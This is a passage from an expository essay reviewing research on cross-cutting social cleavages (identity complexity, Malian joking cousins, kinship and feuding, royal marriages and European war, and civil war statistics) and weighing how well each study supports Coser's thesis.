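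Many psychologists have hoped that multiple memberships would reduce bias. Prati, Crisp and Rubini, in *40 Years of Multiple Social Categorization*, describe a theory that people can handle about four categories at once, and that beyond this number they stop using categories and judge the individual. They cite experiments in which describing an outsider by five categories instead of one reduced bias. Grigoryan's respondents had eight categories and seem to have kept adding them up. Her survey had no single-category condition, so it doesn't contradict those experiments directly, but it suggests that people can keep using categories well past four.

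### How people picture their own groups

Selway's index measures how much groups actually overlap. Sonia Roccas and Marilynn Brewer argued in *Social Identity Complexity* (2002) that it also matters how much people think their own groups overlap. Someone who is both Italian and Catholic may assume that Italians are Catholic and Catholics are Italian, and feel at home only with people who are both. Roccas and Brewer called this a simple identity. A person with a complex identity recognizes that the two groups have different members, and counts all Italians and all Catholics as fellow members.

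Roccas and Brewer also described two arrangements between these extremes. Some people put one group first and treat their other memberships as details about themselves. Others keep their groups separate, thinking of themselves as workers at work and as Catholics at church. Separating groups this way could prevent cross-pressure altogether, since a weaver who never thinks about the parish during a strike does not feel pulled by it.

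People with more complex identities tend to be more tolerant. Prati and colleagues cite surveys that link complexity to support for multiculturalism and affirmative action, and to weaker implicit prejudice. Among Muslim immigrants in the Netherlands, those who saw less overlap between their ethnic group and their other groups showed less bias and kept less distance from the Dutch. These are correlations, and tolerant people may simply mix more widely and notice the variety in their groups. Experiments give some support to the idea that complexity increases tolerance. Subjects who listed several groups they belonged to showed less bias than those who wrote about only one.

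The same research also gives a reason for Simmel's distinction between concentric and intersecting circles. People tend to see their own subgroup as the best example of any larger group that contains it. Germans and French, for example, may both think of themselves as typical Europeans and look down on Greeks as inferior Europeans. A shared larger identity can therefore create a new reason for contempt. Prati and colleagues note that this does not happen with unrelated categories such as nationality and gender, because neither contains the other and so neither can be seen as the best example of the other.

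### Joking cousins in Mali

The experiments described so far involve invented groups or imaginary strangers. Thad Dunning and Lauren Harrison used a real tie that crosses ethnic lines in Mali, where political parties do not form along those lines. Malian surnames link families as "joking cousins", a relationship known as *cousinage*. A Keita and a Coulibaly can trade standard insults and jokes even if they are strangers. The Keita are Malinké and the Coulibaly are Bambara, so the tie joins two ethnic groups.

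Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, set out the design before seeing the results. The researchers filmed actors giving a typical campaign speech and showed it to people throughout Bamako, the capital. They kept the words the same but varied the politician's surname. A viewer called Keita might hear that the speaker was a Konaté (same ethnic group, cousin), a Diané (same group, not a cousin), a Coulibaly (different group, cousin) or a Diallo (different group, not a cousin). The researchers gave some viewers no surname, and gave others their own surname to check whether people merely prefer a namesake.

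In most research on this question, people with ties across ethnic lines usually differ from people without them in many other ways. Assigning the surnames at random avoided this problem, because chance alone decided whether a viewer in Bamako saw a cousin.

*Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting*, a 2009 working paper by Dunning and Harrison, reported that shared ethnicity and cousinage both made a politician's promises more credible, and that neither tie dominated. In the published article (2010), they argued that cousinage helps explain why ethnicity predicts votes poorly in Mali. The experiment is good evidence that a crossing tie can change how people judge a politician from another ethnic group. It is weaker evidence about elections, because the viewers rated an unknown man on a screen. It also did not test how cousins behave in a fight.

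A tie can't soften people's judgement if they don't notice it. In early trials for Dunning and Harrison's experiment, viewers could name the politician's ethnic group from his surname 75% of the time, but they were wrong more often about whether he was a cousin. Even experts disagree about whether some pairs of families are cousins. Dunning and Harrison therefore used pairs that everyone recognizes, such as Keita and Coulibaly. Outside the experiment, where people don't recognize every tie, a list of surnames would overstate how many ties affect their judgement.

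### Sorted parties in the United States

In American politics, memberships that used to cross have become aligned. Mason (2016), in *A cross-cutting calm*, calls this "social sorting". Democrats and Republicans increasingly differ in religion, class and place of residence, so knowing someone's party makes it easier to guess the other three. In Selway's terms, party and religion now cross less. An interview published by the Niskanen Center gives the example of neighbours who vote for different parties but attend the same church, which helps each to see the other as human. Such neighbours have become less common since the 1970s.

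Mason argued that people whose identities line up see a larger difference between the parties, and so react with more anger and enthusiasm when the parties clash. According to the Hoover Institution's *Do Partisans Hate Each Other More Than Ever?*, she found in her later book that this sorting produced stronger emotions than party identity alone, and that both mattered more than extreme views on issues. People with cross-cutting identities were less hostile to the other party.

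A churchgoing Democrat may both feel cross-pressure at election time and judge Republicans more kindly because some of them attend the same church. The evidence does not separate these two effects, and causation could also run the other way. Americans are not randomly assigned to churches or parties, and someone who already dislikes Republicans may leave a congregation full of them.

*The Rise of Affective Polarization* raises the further possibility that voters' opinions have sorted by party along with their social groups. Past research has lacked comparable measures of both kinds of sorting over time and has sometimes treated them as the same thing. Growing hostility between the parties might therefore come more from disagreement than from the loss of shared churches and clubs. Mason's finding that sorted individuals are more emotional could still be right even if sorting explains only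 a small part of the national rise in hostility.

### When one identity takes over

The earlier table shows that crossing fails when people ignore class and care only about religion. Class still divides each faith in two, but the gap between the faiths is the same in Town A and Town B.

In an experiment that Imada and colleagues describe, Americans and Indians cooperated more with people of their own nationality and ignored gender. Of the eight characteristics in Grigoryan's survey, religion had the largest effect, although respondents had ranked it least important to their sense of themselves. People's own rankings of their identities may therefore be a poor way to predict which one will most affect how they treat others.

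Circumstances can also push people towards one identity. Urban and Miller found that when subjects had too much to think about, they treated people who shared one group with them more like complete outsiders. In experiments that Grigoryan reviews, subjects with negative feelings about an outgroup still distinguished among insiders but stopped distinguishing among outsiders. A frightened Catholic worker, for example, would still tell Catholic workers from Catholic owners, but would see the other side only as Protestants. Confusion and fear are common when a conflict is close to violence, so shared class may do less to moderate the worker's view of Protestants when moderation is most needed.

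An appeal to what everyone has in common may not remove bias between crossed groups. In *Crossed categorization in common ingroup contexts*, Crisp, Walsh and Hewstone introduced a larger group that included all the subjects. When the crossed groups were unimportant, subjects then favoured anyone who shared at least one of them. When the groups were important, the additive pattern remained, in which subjects favoured people who shared both groups most and people who shared neither least.

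A second membership can also fail to dampen conflict because it carries no obligation. The Tuareg and the Songhay of northern Mali are joking cousins, like the families in Dunning and Harrison's experiment, but they have fought each other. *What's to love about Mali* (2013), on the blog Bridges from Bamako, reports one Malian's explanation that cousinage between those two peoples is "non-binding".

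## Kin and marriage ties that bring in peacemakers

Relatives and in-laws usually owe each other more than joking cousins do, and anthropologists used their obligations to explain how societies without police or rulers kept most killings from turning into wars. If a man from one kin group kills a man from another, the dead man's relatives have a duty to avenge him, and the killer's relatives have a duty to protect the killer. But some members of each group have a mother, a wife or a sister's children in the other. A feud would force them to choose sides, and they could lose cattle, help with the harvest, or a marriage, so they press both groups to settle for compensation.

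A go-between has to act, unlike others under cross-pressure, who can stay at home. Go-betweens need something to lose on both sides, or one side will take them for the other's agents. They also need enough standing in each group to get a hearing. A young wife living far from her brothers may have a great deal to lose but too little standing for anyone to listen to her.

### The Nuer feud

The best-known example is the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the 1930s. Max Gluckman used Evans-Pritchard's books to make a general argument in a radio talk, published as *The Peace in the Feud* (Gluckman, 1955).

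Among the Nuer, the duty of revenge falls on men related through the male line. Nuer may not marry within their own clan, so a man's mother and wife come from other clans, and he depends on their relatives for help and goodwill. Male-line relatives do not all live together, so a killer may have the dead man's kin as neighbours. The two sides of a feud must not eat or drink together, and this rule is hard to keep among people who herd and fish together. Evans-Pritchard (1940) wrote in *The Nuer* that "corporate life is incompatible with a state of feud".

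After a killing, the killer takes refuge with a leopard-skin chief, a ritual specialist who has no power to command anyone. The chief waits for tempers to cool, asks the killer's relatives how many cattle they can pay, and takes the offer to the dead man's family. The family refuses at first, because accepting quickly would dishonour the dead man. The chief insists, and may threaten a curse, until they can give way without shame. Most of the pressure to settle comes from in-laws and neighbours, but both sides recognize the chief's standing as a mediator.

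Gluckman argued that custom first divides people and then reunites them. The rule against marrying within the clan separates clans, but it also requires men to find wives in other clans. He quoted a saying about such neighbours: "They are our enemies; we marry them."

The pressure to settle disputes weakens with distance. Nuer who live close together usually settle quickly, but Evans-Pritchard also described a long feud between two sections of the Lou tribe, in which all the villages of each section would combine to fight. Marriage and everyday contact both become rarer with distance, so their effects are hard to separate in the Nuer evidence. Okamura and Glickman disagreed about how much weight Evans-Pritchard had given to descent in an exchange over *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*. Okamura argued that Evans-Pritchard had treated the feud as dependent on who lived together as well as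 on the male line.

Kinship could also cut across the boundary between peoples. In the nineteenth century, the Nuer conquered land from the neighbouring Dinka and then absorbed many Dinka into their communities. Johnson (2009), in *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars*, found that kinship ties then brought some Nuer groups closer to particular Dinka groups than to more distant Nuer relatives. Because these ties followed the conquest, they are evidence that kinship can change alliances after a war, but not that it can prevent one.

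### A killing among the Plateau Tonga

While Gluckman interpreted another anthropologist's general account of feuds, Elizabeth Colson followed a particular killing among the Plateau Tonga, a people of what is now Zambia who traditionally had no central ruler. The Tonga trace descent through the mother, and members of each kin group live scattered over many villages, so a villager has neighbours from several groups. Villagers also have obligations to their father's and spouse's groups as well as their mother's.

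*Social Control and Vengeance in Plateau Tonga Society* (Colson 1953) describes a case in which a man of the Eland clan killed a man of the Lion clan. The colonial authorities jailed the killer, but this did not settle the matter between the two kin groups, because the dead man's relatives still had a claim to compensation. Relations between Elands and Lions broke down, although they lived in the same villages and had intermarried. An Eland woman with a Lion husband belonged to the killer's clan, and so did her children, though their father was a Lion. People in such positions had the strongest reasons to want a settlement, and they pressed for one.

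The case fits the mechanism closely, but kin and in-laws were not keeping the peace on their own. A colonial government was holding the killer and would have punished anyone who took revenge. A single case also cannot show how often pressure from kin and in-laws fails, so anthropologists turned to comparisons across many societies.

### Does marrying out bring peace?

If marriages between groups create peacemakers, societies in which people marry outside their own community should have less feuding and war between communities. *On the emergence of large-scale human social integration* (Grueter and White, 2014) reviews the evidence, which is divided. Ethnographers credited intermarriage with helping to keep the peace among the Iroquois of North America and the peoples of the Upper Xingu in Brazil. In a sample of foraging societies, Kelly (2000) found relatively little warfare where more than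 60% of marriages joined different local communities. But Kang (1979) compared feuding in societies that marry out and societies that marry in, and found no support for the idea. Hayano also found no pacifying effect among the Tauna Awa of New Guinea.

Grueter and White ran their own test on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 mostly preindustrial societies chosen to represent the world's regions and cultures. Coders had rated 152 of these for internal war, meaning war between communities of the same society. The analysis allowed for the tendency of neighbouring societies and those with related languages to resemble each other. Marriage between communities did not predict how often they fought. Trade in food was associated with slightly less internal war, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

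Kelly's finding therefore supports the thesis, while Kang's, Hayano's and Grueter and White's do not. However, the comparisons across societies are an imprecise test, because they rate each society as a whole, and a village may marry into one neighbour and fight another. Communities also don't choose their in-laws at random. If they arrange marriages with the neighbours they most fear, the marriages could prevent many wars and still show no correlation with peace. The comparisons can also overstate the effect of marriage, because, as *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* points out, groups that already tolerate each other find it easier to intermarry.

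Marriage can also help people to fight. Grueter and White cite research on the Yanomamö of the Amazon in which men whose families exchanged wives also joined each other in lethal raids. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* similarly argues that marrying out creates a wide circle of relatives who have an interest in restraining the young but can also be called on as allies in a fight. In-laws are well placed to mediate a quarrel with their own group, but they are also useful recruits when the quarrel is with somebody else. Frequent intermarriage also did not prevent the mass killings of the 1990s in Bosnia and Rwanda.

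### Where brothers live

Where a couple lives after the wedding predicts conflict better than whom they marry. In 1960 the Dutch anthropologists H. U. E. Thoden van Velzen and W. van Wetering found more internal aggression in societies where related men stay together than in societies where they disperse. Keith and Charlotte Otterbein (1965) found a similar pattern for feuding in a sample of 50 societies. They called these localized groups of related men, whose members can quickly gather to defend or avenge one another, "fraternal interest groups". Grueter and White also linked residence with the husband's family to more internal war, and the link was stronger in societies that often fought outsiders.

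These findings support a narrower version of the thesis. When wives move to their husbands' villages, marriages still join the villages, but brothers and male cousins stay on the same side. When husbands move, brothers scatter, and a man who attacks the next village may have to fight his own brother. This difference could explain why marrying out has little effect by itself. In many societies that marry out, the people with family on both sides are wives, who may have no say in whether the men fight. The comparisons did not measure women's influence, so this last point is a guess.

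Fighting between neighbours may produce the groups of brothers, rather than the reverse. Carol and Melvin Ember argued in 1971 that families keep their sons at home because they need defenders against nearby enemies.

### Peace at home and war abroad

The Mundurucú of the Brazilian Amazon were an extreme case of male relatives being scattered across villages. They traced descent through the father, but husbands moved to their wives' villages, so each village contained men from many male lines. A war between villages would have set male-line relatives against each other. In *Intergroup Hostility and Social Cohesion* (1957), Robert Murphy reported that Mundurucú villages were at peace with one another while their men travelled great distances to take heads from other peoples. He thought these wars gave the men an outlet for hostility they could not express at home, much like Coser's safety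 valves.

Murphy's account supports the claim that crossing ties restrain conflict among the people they connect. It gives no reason to expect less violence overall, since outsiders had no relatives among the Mundurucú to plead for them. It also relies largely on people's memories, because headhunting had ended long before Murphy arrived.

Ember and Ember (2004) report in *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* that societies with more feuding or internal war generally have more external war too. They cite the Otterbeins and the political scientist Marc Howard Ross, who published his analyses of 90 preindustrial societies in 1985 and 1993. On average, a society at peace with itself is less likely to attack its neighbours, which makes the Mundurucú look unusual.

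Grueter and White reject Ross's further idea that violence begins locally and then spreads outwards. In one set of ratings they use, 40 societies had more external than internal war and only 8 had the reverse. This is compatible with Ross's correlation between internal and external war, since the two can rise and fall together even if one is more common. Neither result directly tests Coser's thesis, because comparing internal and external war does not show whether cross-cutting ties reduce either.

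### When kinship spreads a fight

The comparisons so far might reflect an unmeasured difference between the societies, such as poverty or a history of invasion. Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2020), in *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa*, used a stronger design to study one form of kinship. In a segmentary lineage society, people trace descent through only one parent's line. The line divides into branches, which divide again, and these branches organize politics and influence where people live. If two brothers' sons quarrel, each brother's descendants support their own man, but both branches unite if an outsider attacks either of them.

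These memberships are concentric, like those of Simmel's medieval craftsman, so each quarrel has two obvious sides and nobody belongs to both. Among the Tonga, by contrast, people can join or leave villages, and a village need not coincide with a line of descent.

Gluckman used the Nuer to show how kinship ends feuds. This argument faces a difficulty because the Nuer are also a standard example of a segmentary lineage society, and Moscona and colleagues use them to show how kinship enlarges feuds. Evans-Pritchard described both effects. The duty to fight passes through the male line, while much of the pressure for peace comes through mothers, wives and neighbours. It is unclear which is usually stronger.

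Moscona and colleagues used older ethnographies to classify 145 African ethnic groups as segmentary (74) or not (71), then counted violent events in each group's territory between 1997 and 2014. After adjusting for country, geography and history, they report about twice as many deadly incidents for the segmentary groups, but their coefficient of about 1.1 on a logarithmic scale implies closer to three times as many.

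To isolate the effect of kinship, they then studied 68 pairs of neighbouring groups in which only one group was segmentary. They divided the land into squares of 10 by 10 kilometres and compared squares within 60 kilometres of the shared border. Climate, terrain and distance from the capital change gradually across such a border, while kinship organization changes abruptly. Conflict also rose abruptly on the segmentary side. Eleven other features they checked, including elevation, oil and colonial railways, showed no such jump. Conflict also didn't jump at borders between groups that had the same lineage system but differed in political centralization or type of settlement.

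The jump at the border was 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations, much smaller than the difference of 0.33 to 0.62 in the wider comparison. This is partly because people from both groups live on each side near the border. When Moscona and colleagues accounted for this mixing, the estimated effect was about three and a half times as large.

Their other tests suggest that lineages matter most once a fight has begun. The last column below converts their coefficients into ratios.

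| Deaths in the incident | Average incidents per ethnic group | Incidents in segmentary groups relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.1 times |
| 1 to 10 | 41 | 3.1 times |
| 11 to 100 | 12 | 3.8 times |
| More than 100 | 2.5 | 9.5 times |

The difference was also larger for incidents that followed recent fighting between the same parties. In an average year 18% of ongoing conflicts ended, and segmentary organization lowered the chance of a conflict ending by about 8 percentage points. Its effect on whether a new conflict began was smaller and less consistent. This pattern would be expected if relatives have a duty to join in, since that duty turns small quarrels into large ones without necessarily causing more of them.

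Where couples live does not explain the result, because segmentary and other groups were about equally likely to have wives move to their husbands' homes. The study is good evidence that strong kin ties can worsen conflict when they nest inside one another. It supports the claim about crossing ties only indirectly, because Moscona and colleagues did not count marriages or go-betweens, and their comparison groups included societies organized by age as well as by village.

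### Deaths in royal families

European monarchs provide a more direct test, because historians know whom they married, when their relatives died and whom they fought. Benzell and Cooke (2021), in *A Network of Thrones*, linked royal genealogies to records of war between Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918. They joined all living parents, children, siblings and spouses into one network and counted the steps between each pair of rulers. If one ruler's son had married another's daughter, the rulers were three steps apart.

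A simple comparison found no consistent relationship between these ties and war. But dynasties often arranged marriages to end or avert a war, so the most closely connected rulers may have been those most likely to fight. The same problem weakens the cross-cultural tests of marrying out.

Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at how ties ended. The idea came from Erasmus, who warned in 1516 that a marriage could not secure lasting peace because the bond would break when either spouse died. Rulers choose when to make a marriage but not when a princess dies in childbirth. In the working paper, Benzell and Cooke (2018) identified 274 people who had died while on the shortest path between two rulers. They excluded 12 whose deaths might have been political, such as assassinations or executions. They then compared each pair of monarchies in the five years after such a death with the same pair at other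 times.

A typical death lengthened the path by about as much as a move from four steps to five. It raised the chance that the two countries were at war in a given year by about 1.65 percentage points, against an average of 4%. Wars became more likely both to start and to continue. The same estimates imply that if two rulers were connected only by their children's marriage, losing that connection would make them 9.2 percentage points more likely to be at war each year. The American Economic Association's *Family ties* (2021) reports that the published version puts this increase at 9.5 points.

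Deaths of close relatives in general were not followed by more war, which suggests that the lost connection mattered, rather than other effects of a death such as upsetting a ruler or disrupting a government. However, war was already somewhat more frequent just before the deaths that broke a connection. Benzell and Cooke suggest that some of these people had become too ill to play their part, or that chroniclers dated wars from earlier skirmishes. Both explanations are plausible but leave some doubt. The method also measures only the loss of ties, so it does not show that a new marriage between unconnected families would reduce war by the same amount.

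Shared ancestry had no such benefit. Rulers whose closest common ancestor was a grandparent were about 2 points more likely to be at war than unrelated rulers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Common descent gives two rulers claims to the same throne, but a grandparent who has died can no longer carry messages between them. In 1914 the German emperor and the Russian tsar, who were related through Queen Victoria's family, exchanged telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky" but still went to war. The emperor reportedly said that his grandmother Victoria would never have allowed it. Both men might have listened to her, but she had died in 1901.

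Living relatives may have kept the peace for reasons other than affection. A princess at a foreign court could act as an envoy, a hostage or a spy, and the data do not show which role mattered most. Royal ties could also widen a war, as Yanomamö marriages did. Frederick V of the Palatinate accepted the Bohemian crown in 1619, and the Habsburgs moved against him. He was related to the rulers of England, Denmark and Brandenburg, all of whom eventually entered the Thirty Years' War.

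Benzell and Cooke estimate that growing family ties between monarchs explain nearly half of the decline in European war after 1800. That estimate is probably too high, because they found a larger effect earlier in the period, when monarchs had more power over foreign policy, but much of the growth in royal ties came in the nineteenth century, when parliaments and professional diplomats were taking over.

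## Obstacles to raising a rebellion: the civil war studies

Most research on cross-cutting cleavages and civil war concerns how difficult it is for a rebel leader to raise an army, whereas the rulers whose marriages Benzell and Cooke studied already had armies. The argument about recruitment does not require contact between the two sides, as the argument about go-betweens does, since a revolt can fail simply because too few people join.

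Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, name three obstacles that a rebel leader faces where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity. Fewer potential fighters identify with the group's nationalist goals, the leader has less control over the group's members, and the members communicate less with one another.

These obstacles matter because most people stand to lose more than they gain by joining a rebellion. Fighters risk death, while people who stay at home share in any victory. Social scientists call this the collective-action problem. Selway (2017) reviewed more than fifty studies in *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* and criticised much of the research on inequality and war for leaving out how rebels overcome this problem.

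### One recruiter in two countries

Suppose a recruiter wants an independent state for the one million speakers of a minority language. In one country, nearly all of them are poor, live in the same highlands and practise a faith of their own. In another, half are poor, half live in the highlands and half practise the minority faith, and the three traits are unrelated. Only an eighth of the second group, or 125,000 people, are poor highlanders of the minority faith.

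The recruiter must first persuade people that they share a grievance. Gubler, Selway and Varshney (2016), in *Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence*, explain that this is easier in the first country because people whose poverty follows ethnic lines see the evidence every day and need less persuading. In the second country, half the people the recruiter approaches are not poor, and some of them employ the other half. A poor labourer may blame a landlord who speaks the same language. Half the group also worships with the people it would have to fight.

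An independent state also needs territory. The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft argued in 2002 that a group must expect to be able to take the land it wants and believe its claim is legitimate. People who are already concentrated in the highlands, and think of themselves as "sons of the soil", meet both conditions more easily than people scattered across a country's cities.

The recruiter also has more control in the highlands, knowing where to find possible fighters and being able to hide among them from the army. Neighbours notice who has refused to join and can shun that person. The threat of being shunned gives people a reason to join, which is one way to overcome the collective-action problem. A shop assistant in the capital of the second country can refuse more safely, because most of her customers and workmates speak the majority language. She could even report the recruiter to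 the police.

The recruiter also has to spread news, such as where to meet or which village the army has entered. This is easy among people who live close together. In the second country, the news would have to cross mixed neighbourhoods, where it is more likely to reach the government.

Only the first obstacle closely resembles Coser's argument about people with several loyalties. The other two concern geography and coercion. The second country may stay peaceful partly because the group is too scattered for the recruiter to frighten people into joining, which would be true even if its members hated the majority.

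The number of sympathisers may also matter less than it seems, because a guerrilla army would need only a small fraction of those 125,000 poor highlanders. In the second country, the recruiter has no easy way to find them, hide among them or control them.

India and Sri Lanka show the contrast on a larger scale. Gubler and his co-authors point out that most Sinhalese in Sri Lanka are Buddhist and most Tamils are Hindu, whereas India's Muslims usually share a regional language with their Hindu neighbours. Sri Lanka had a long separatist war. In India, Varshney had found strong demands for secession only where ethnicity, religion and region coincide, as in Nagaland and Mizoram. These cases fit the theory but are weak tests of it because they helped to inspire it.

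### Selway's test of ethnicity and religion

Early statistical work gave little evidence that social divisions predict civil war. Fearon and Laitin (2003) found that measures of cultural diversity and grievance did not predict where wars began. Wars were more likely in countries with conditions that help insurgents, such as poverty (which Fearon and Laitin took as a sign of weak policing), rough terrain and a large population.

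Studies of this kind covered one cleavage at a time. In *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset*, Selway instead tested ethno-religious cross-cuttingness, measured by the CC score for ethnicity and religion. Some of the survey data behind the score come from unexpected sources, such as World Health Organization studies of ageing from the 1980s and early 1990s.

The outcome was civil war onset, the start of a new war in a given country and year. Selway took several controls from Fearon and Laitin, including a democracy score from −10 to +10 and whether a country had territory with at least 10,000 people that was separated from the capital's landmass by other land or by 100 kilometres of water. Countries that have recently had a war are more likely to have another, so he tried three ways of allowing for past wars. In one, the added risk halves about every three years. The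 choice made little difference to the main results.

Because researchers disagree about what counts as a civil war, Selway used several lists, including Fearon and Laitin's, the Correlates of War, and a version of the Uppsala/PRIO conflict data limited to conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He treated the additional lists mainly as checks on the result. They are useful as checks, but they are not separate tests because they contain many of the same wars.

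Measures of a single cleavage, such as ethnic fractionalization, did not predict onset in Selway's models. Crossing did, but only in interaction with ethnic fractionalization, which means that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. If ERC is the ethno-religious crossing score and EF is ethnic fractionalization, a simple model of this kind is:

log-odds of onset = a + b₁ERC + b₂EF + b₃(ERC × EF) + controls

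The effect of crossing is then b₁ + b₃EF, so it varies with EF. The table illustrates this with invented coefficients, b₁ = 0.5 and b₃ = −3.

| Ethnic fractionalization | Change in log-odds when crossing rises from 0 to 1 | Odds of onset are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | −1.9 | 0.15 |

An interaction between cross-cutting and ethnic fractionalization makes theoretical sense. When one ethnic group makes up 95% of the population and another the remaining 5%, fractionalization is about 0.1 and a rebel recruiter has few people to approach, whatever their religion. There is then little rebellion for cross-cutting to prevent. But Coser did not limit his thesis to ethnically diverse societies, and Selway's result supports it only in those societies.

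### "Nearly twelve times less probable"

Gubler and Selway added class and region. They used survey data on 102 countries and three lists of wars, and found that civil war onset was on average "nearly twelve times less probable" in societies where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity.

According to Selway's later review, economic inequality between ethnic groups was associated with more civil war, especially when the groups also lived in separate regions and had different religions. The twelvefold figure describes these three cleavages combined, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole effect to any one of them or to divide it equally among them.

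How much risk a country avoids depends on the risk it started with, which a ratio does not show. The next table shows three hypothetical yearly risks for a country whose divisions coincide, along with each risk divided by twelve. The last two columns give the chance of at least one onset in 25 years if the yearly risk stays constant. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for real countries.

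| Yearly risk, divisions coincide | Yearly risk, divisions cross | 25-year risk, divisions coincide | 25-year risk, divisions cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.05% | 14% | 1% |
| 2.4% | 0.2% | 46% | 5% |
| 6% | 0.5% | 79% | 12% |

If the ratio is right, crossing matters most in countries that are already in danger for other reasons. It prevents about 13 wars per 100 countries over 25 years in the first row, and about 67 in the last. A very safe country would gain little, since its risk is already close to zero before crossing cuts it to a twelfth.

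When ethnicity and class cross fully, ethnic groups have similar spreads of income. Low crossing between them is therefore close to what other researchers call *horizontal inequality*, or inequality between groups, and Selway treats crossing and horizontal inequality as opposites on one scale. People in a poor ethnic group may rebel because they resent being poor, rather than because they lack divided loyalties, and the crossing score cannot separate these explanations.

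Huber and Mayoral (2012) reached a similar result on income with different data. They used more than 200 surveys from 89 countries to split each country's inequality into inequality between ethnic groups, inequality within them, and the overlap between their incomes. They found a robust relationship between group-based measures of income differences and conflict. This makes it less likely that the income part of Gubler and Selway's finding is an accident of one dataset, but it does not support the parts about region or religion.

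### Ethnic wars and class wars

Rebels who cannot mobilize one ethnic group might try a different appeal. *A Call to Arms* (2025) points out that they can enlarge their pool of recruits by appealing to broader segments of society. In the second country, a revolt of the poor could draw on speakers of both languages.

In *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, Siroky and Hechter (2016) asked when a society is prone to ethnic conflict and when it is prone to class conflict. They argued that people unite around ethnicity when inequality is high between ethnic groups and low within them, and are more likely to unite around class when the reverse is true. Data from over 100 countries supported the theory.

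Town A, where faith and class coincide, and Town B, where they cross, are extreme versions of these two patterns. Siroky and Hechter's theory would predict religious conflict in Town A and class conflict in Town B.

This is a problem for Coser because his argument is symmetrical. If class divides the members of a faith, faith also divides the members of a class. Selway's index also gives the same score whichever cleavage comes first. Siroky and Hechter's theory is not symmetrical, because people can see from differences in income whom they have reason to resent, but not necessarily from a difference in religion alone.

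Cross-cutting cleavages could therefore turn some ethnic wars into class wars without making a society safer. Gubler and Selway found fewer civil wars where ethnicity crossed other cleavages, which suggests that this substitution is far from complete. But a low rate of ethnic war alone would be poor evidence for Coser's thesis.

Siroky and Hechter's study is also less independent of Gubler and Selway's than it looks. Both use Selway's scores and the same two sources of war data, and Selway's review lists 102 countries for each. An error in the scores could therefore affect both studies. In the review's table of cross-national research, Siroky and Hechter's is the only civil war study by other researchers for which Selway's dataset is listed as the source.

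### Whether language or religion matters more

Selway's index weights language and religion equally, although many scholars have thought religious divisions more likely to cause violence. If they were right, it would matter a great deal whether a rebel group shared a religion with its opponents. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2017) tested the idea in *Language, Religion, and Ethnic Civil War*, which covers ethnic groups between 1946 and 2009.

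They paired each group with the politically dominant group in its country and recorded how far the two differed in language and in religion. The data include up to three languages and three religions per group, so the Yoruba of Nigeria, for example, count as one group with several faiths. The outcome was the start of an armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths. Language differences predicted conflict in all four main models. They were a significantly stronger predictor than religious differences in two of the models, and the other two showed no significant difference between language and religion.

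Toft objected in 2021 that such a low threshold let in minor conflicts. When she repeated the analysis with wars that had killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the results for language were much weaker. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt replied in *Getting Religion Wrong* (2024) that language still predicted war in three of the four models, at the lenient 10% significance level or better, and that religion did no better than language in any of them. When they used another list of wars with 1,000 deaths, language was clearly the more dangerous division in three of the four models.

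Their reply is convincing on the narrow point that religion is not uniquely dangerous. *Killing in the name of …?*, a Danish study, also supports treating different types of ethnic group alike when explaining why political conflicts turn violent.

The model most relevant to Coser's thesis separates pairs of groups that differ only in language, only in religion, or in both. Pairs that differed only in language were still at higher risk, so a shared religion does not eliminate the risk associated with a language division. The Kurdish insurgency in Turkey is an example, since most Kurds and most Turks are Sunni Muslims. A shared religion might still reduce the risk. Testing this would require comparing groups that differ in both respects with groups that differ in only one, but Bormann and his co-authors set out to compare language with religion.

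### Few wars and many combinations

Civil wars are rare, which limits what any comparison of countries can establish. Selway's full dataset includes only 37 countries that had one. Gubler and Selway used an earlier version with fewer countries, so their data probably included no more than 37 countries with a civil war.

Their main comparison depends on three kinds of crossing at once. Splitting the 102 countries into high and low halves on each score would give eight groups of about 13 countries, assuming the scores are unrelated. Over forty years, each group would provide about 520 country-years of data. If 12 wars began in the group with three low scores and one in the group with three high scores, the ratio would be twelve to one. One more war in the second group would cut it to six to one.

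Gubler and Selway's estimate is probably more stable than this example because their regression also uses countries with intermediate scores, but it assumes that risk changes in a regular way between the extremes. The same applies to Selway's interaction between crossing and fractionalization, which also requires enough diverse countries at both ends of the crossing scale. His data cover fewer than half the countries of sub-Saharan Africa, which scholars often describe as the most ethnically diverse region. The direction of these findings therefore deserves more confidence than the figure of twelve.

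### Surveys taken after the wars

Most of the surveys date from the 1980s or later, while the wars go back to the 1940s. One of Selway's sources covered Sri Lanka in 1990, seven years after the war with the Tamil separatists began. If wars make cleavages coincide, low scores could be a result of war rather than a cause.

War can itself make ethnicity and region coincide. Before the war of 1992–1995, Bosnia's Muslims, Serbs and Croats lived in many of the same districts. Expulsion and flight then separated them. A survey taken afterwards would find that ethnicity and region coincided closely, and a careless reader could mistake this for the reason for the war.

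Selway's scores were stable over time, which he took as support for his view that ethnic and religious identities are hard to change, especially once they are the basis of a conflict. This is reasonable for language and religion, but two surveys taken after a war cannot show what the country was like before it.

The reply is much weaker for income and region, which make up two thirds of Gubler and Selway's argument. In their study of Indonesia, Gubler and colleagues report that both kinds of crossing changed in various districts during the 1980s and early 1990s, as Muslims and Christians moved to new places and industries. A score from 2000 may therefore be a poor guide to conditions in 1970, even in a country that had seen no fighting.

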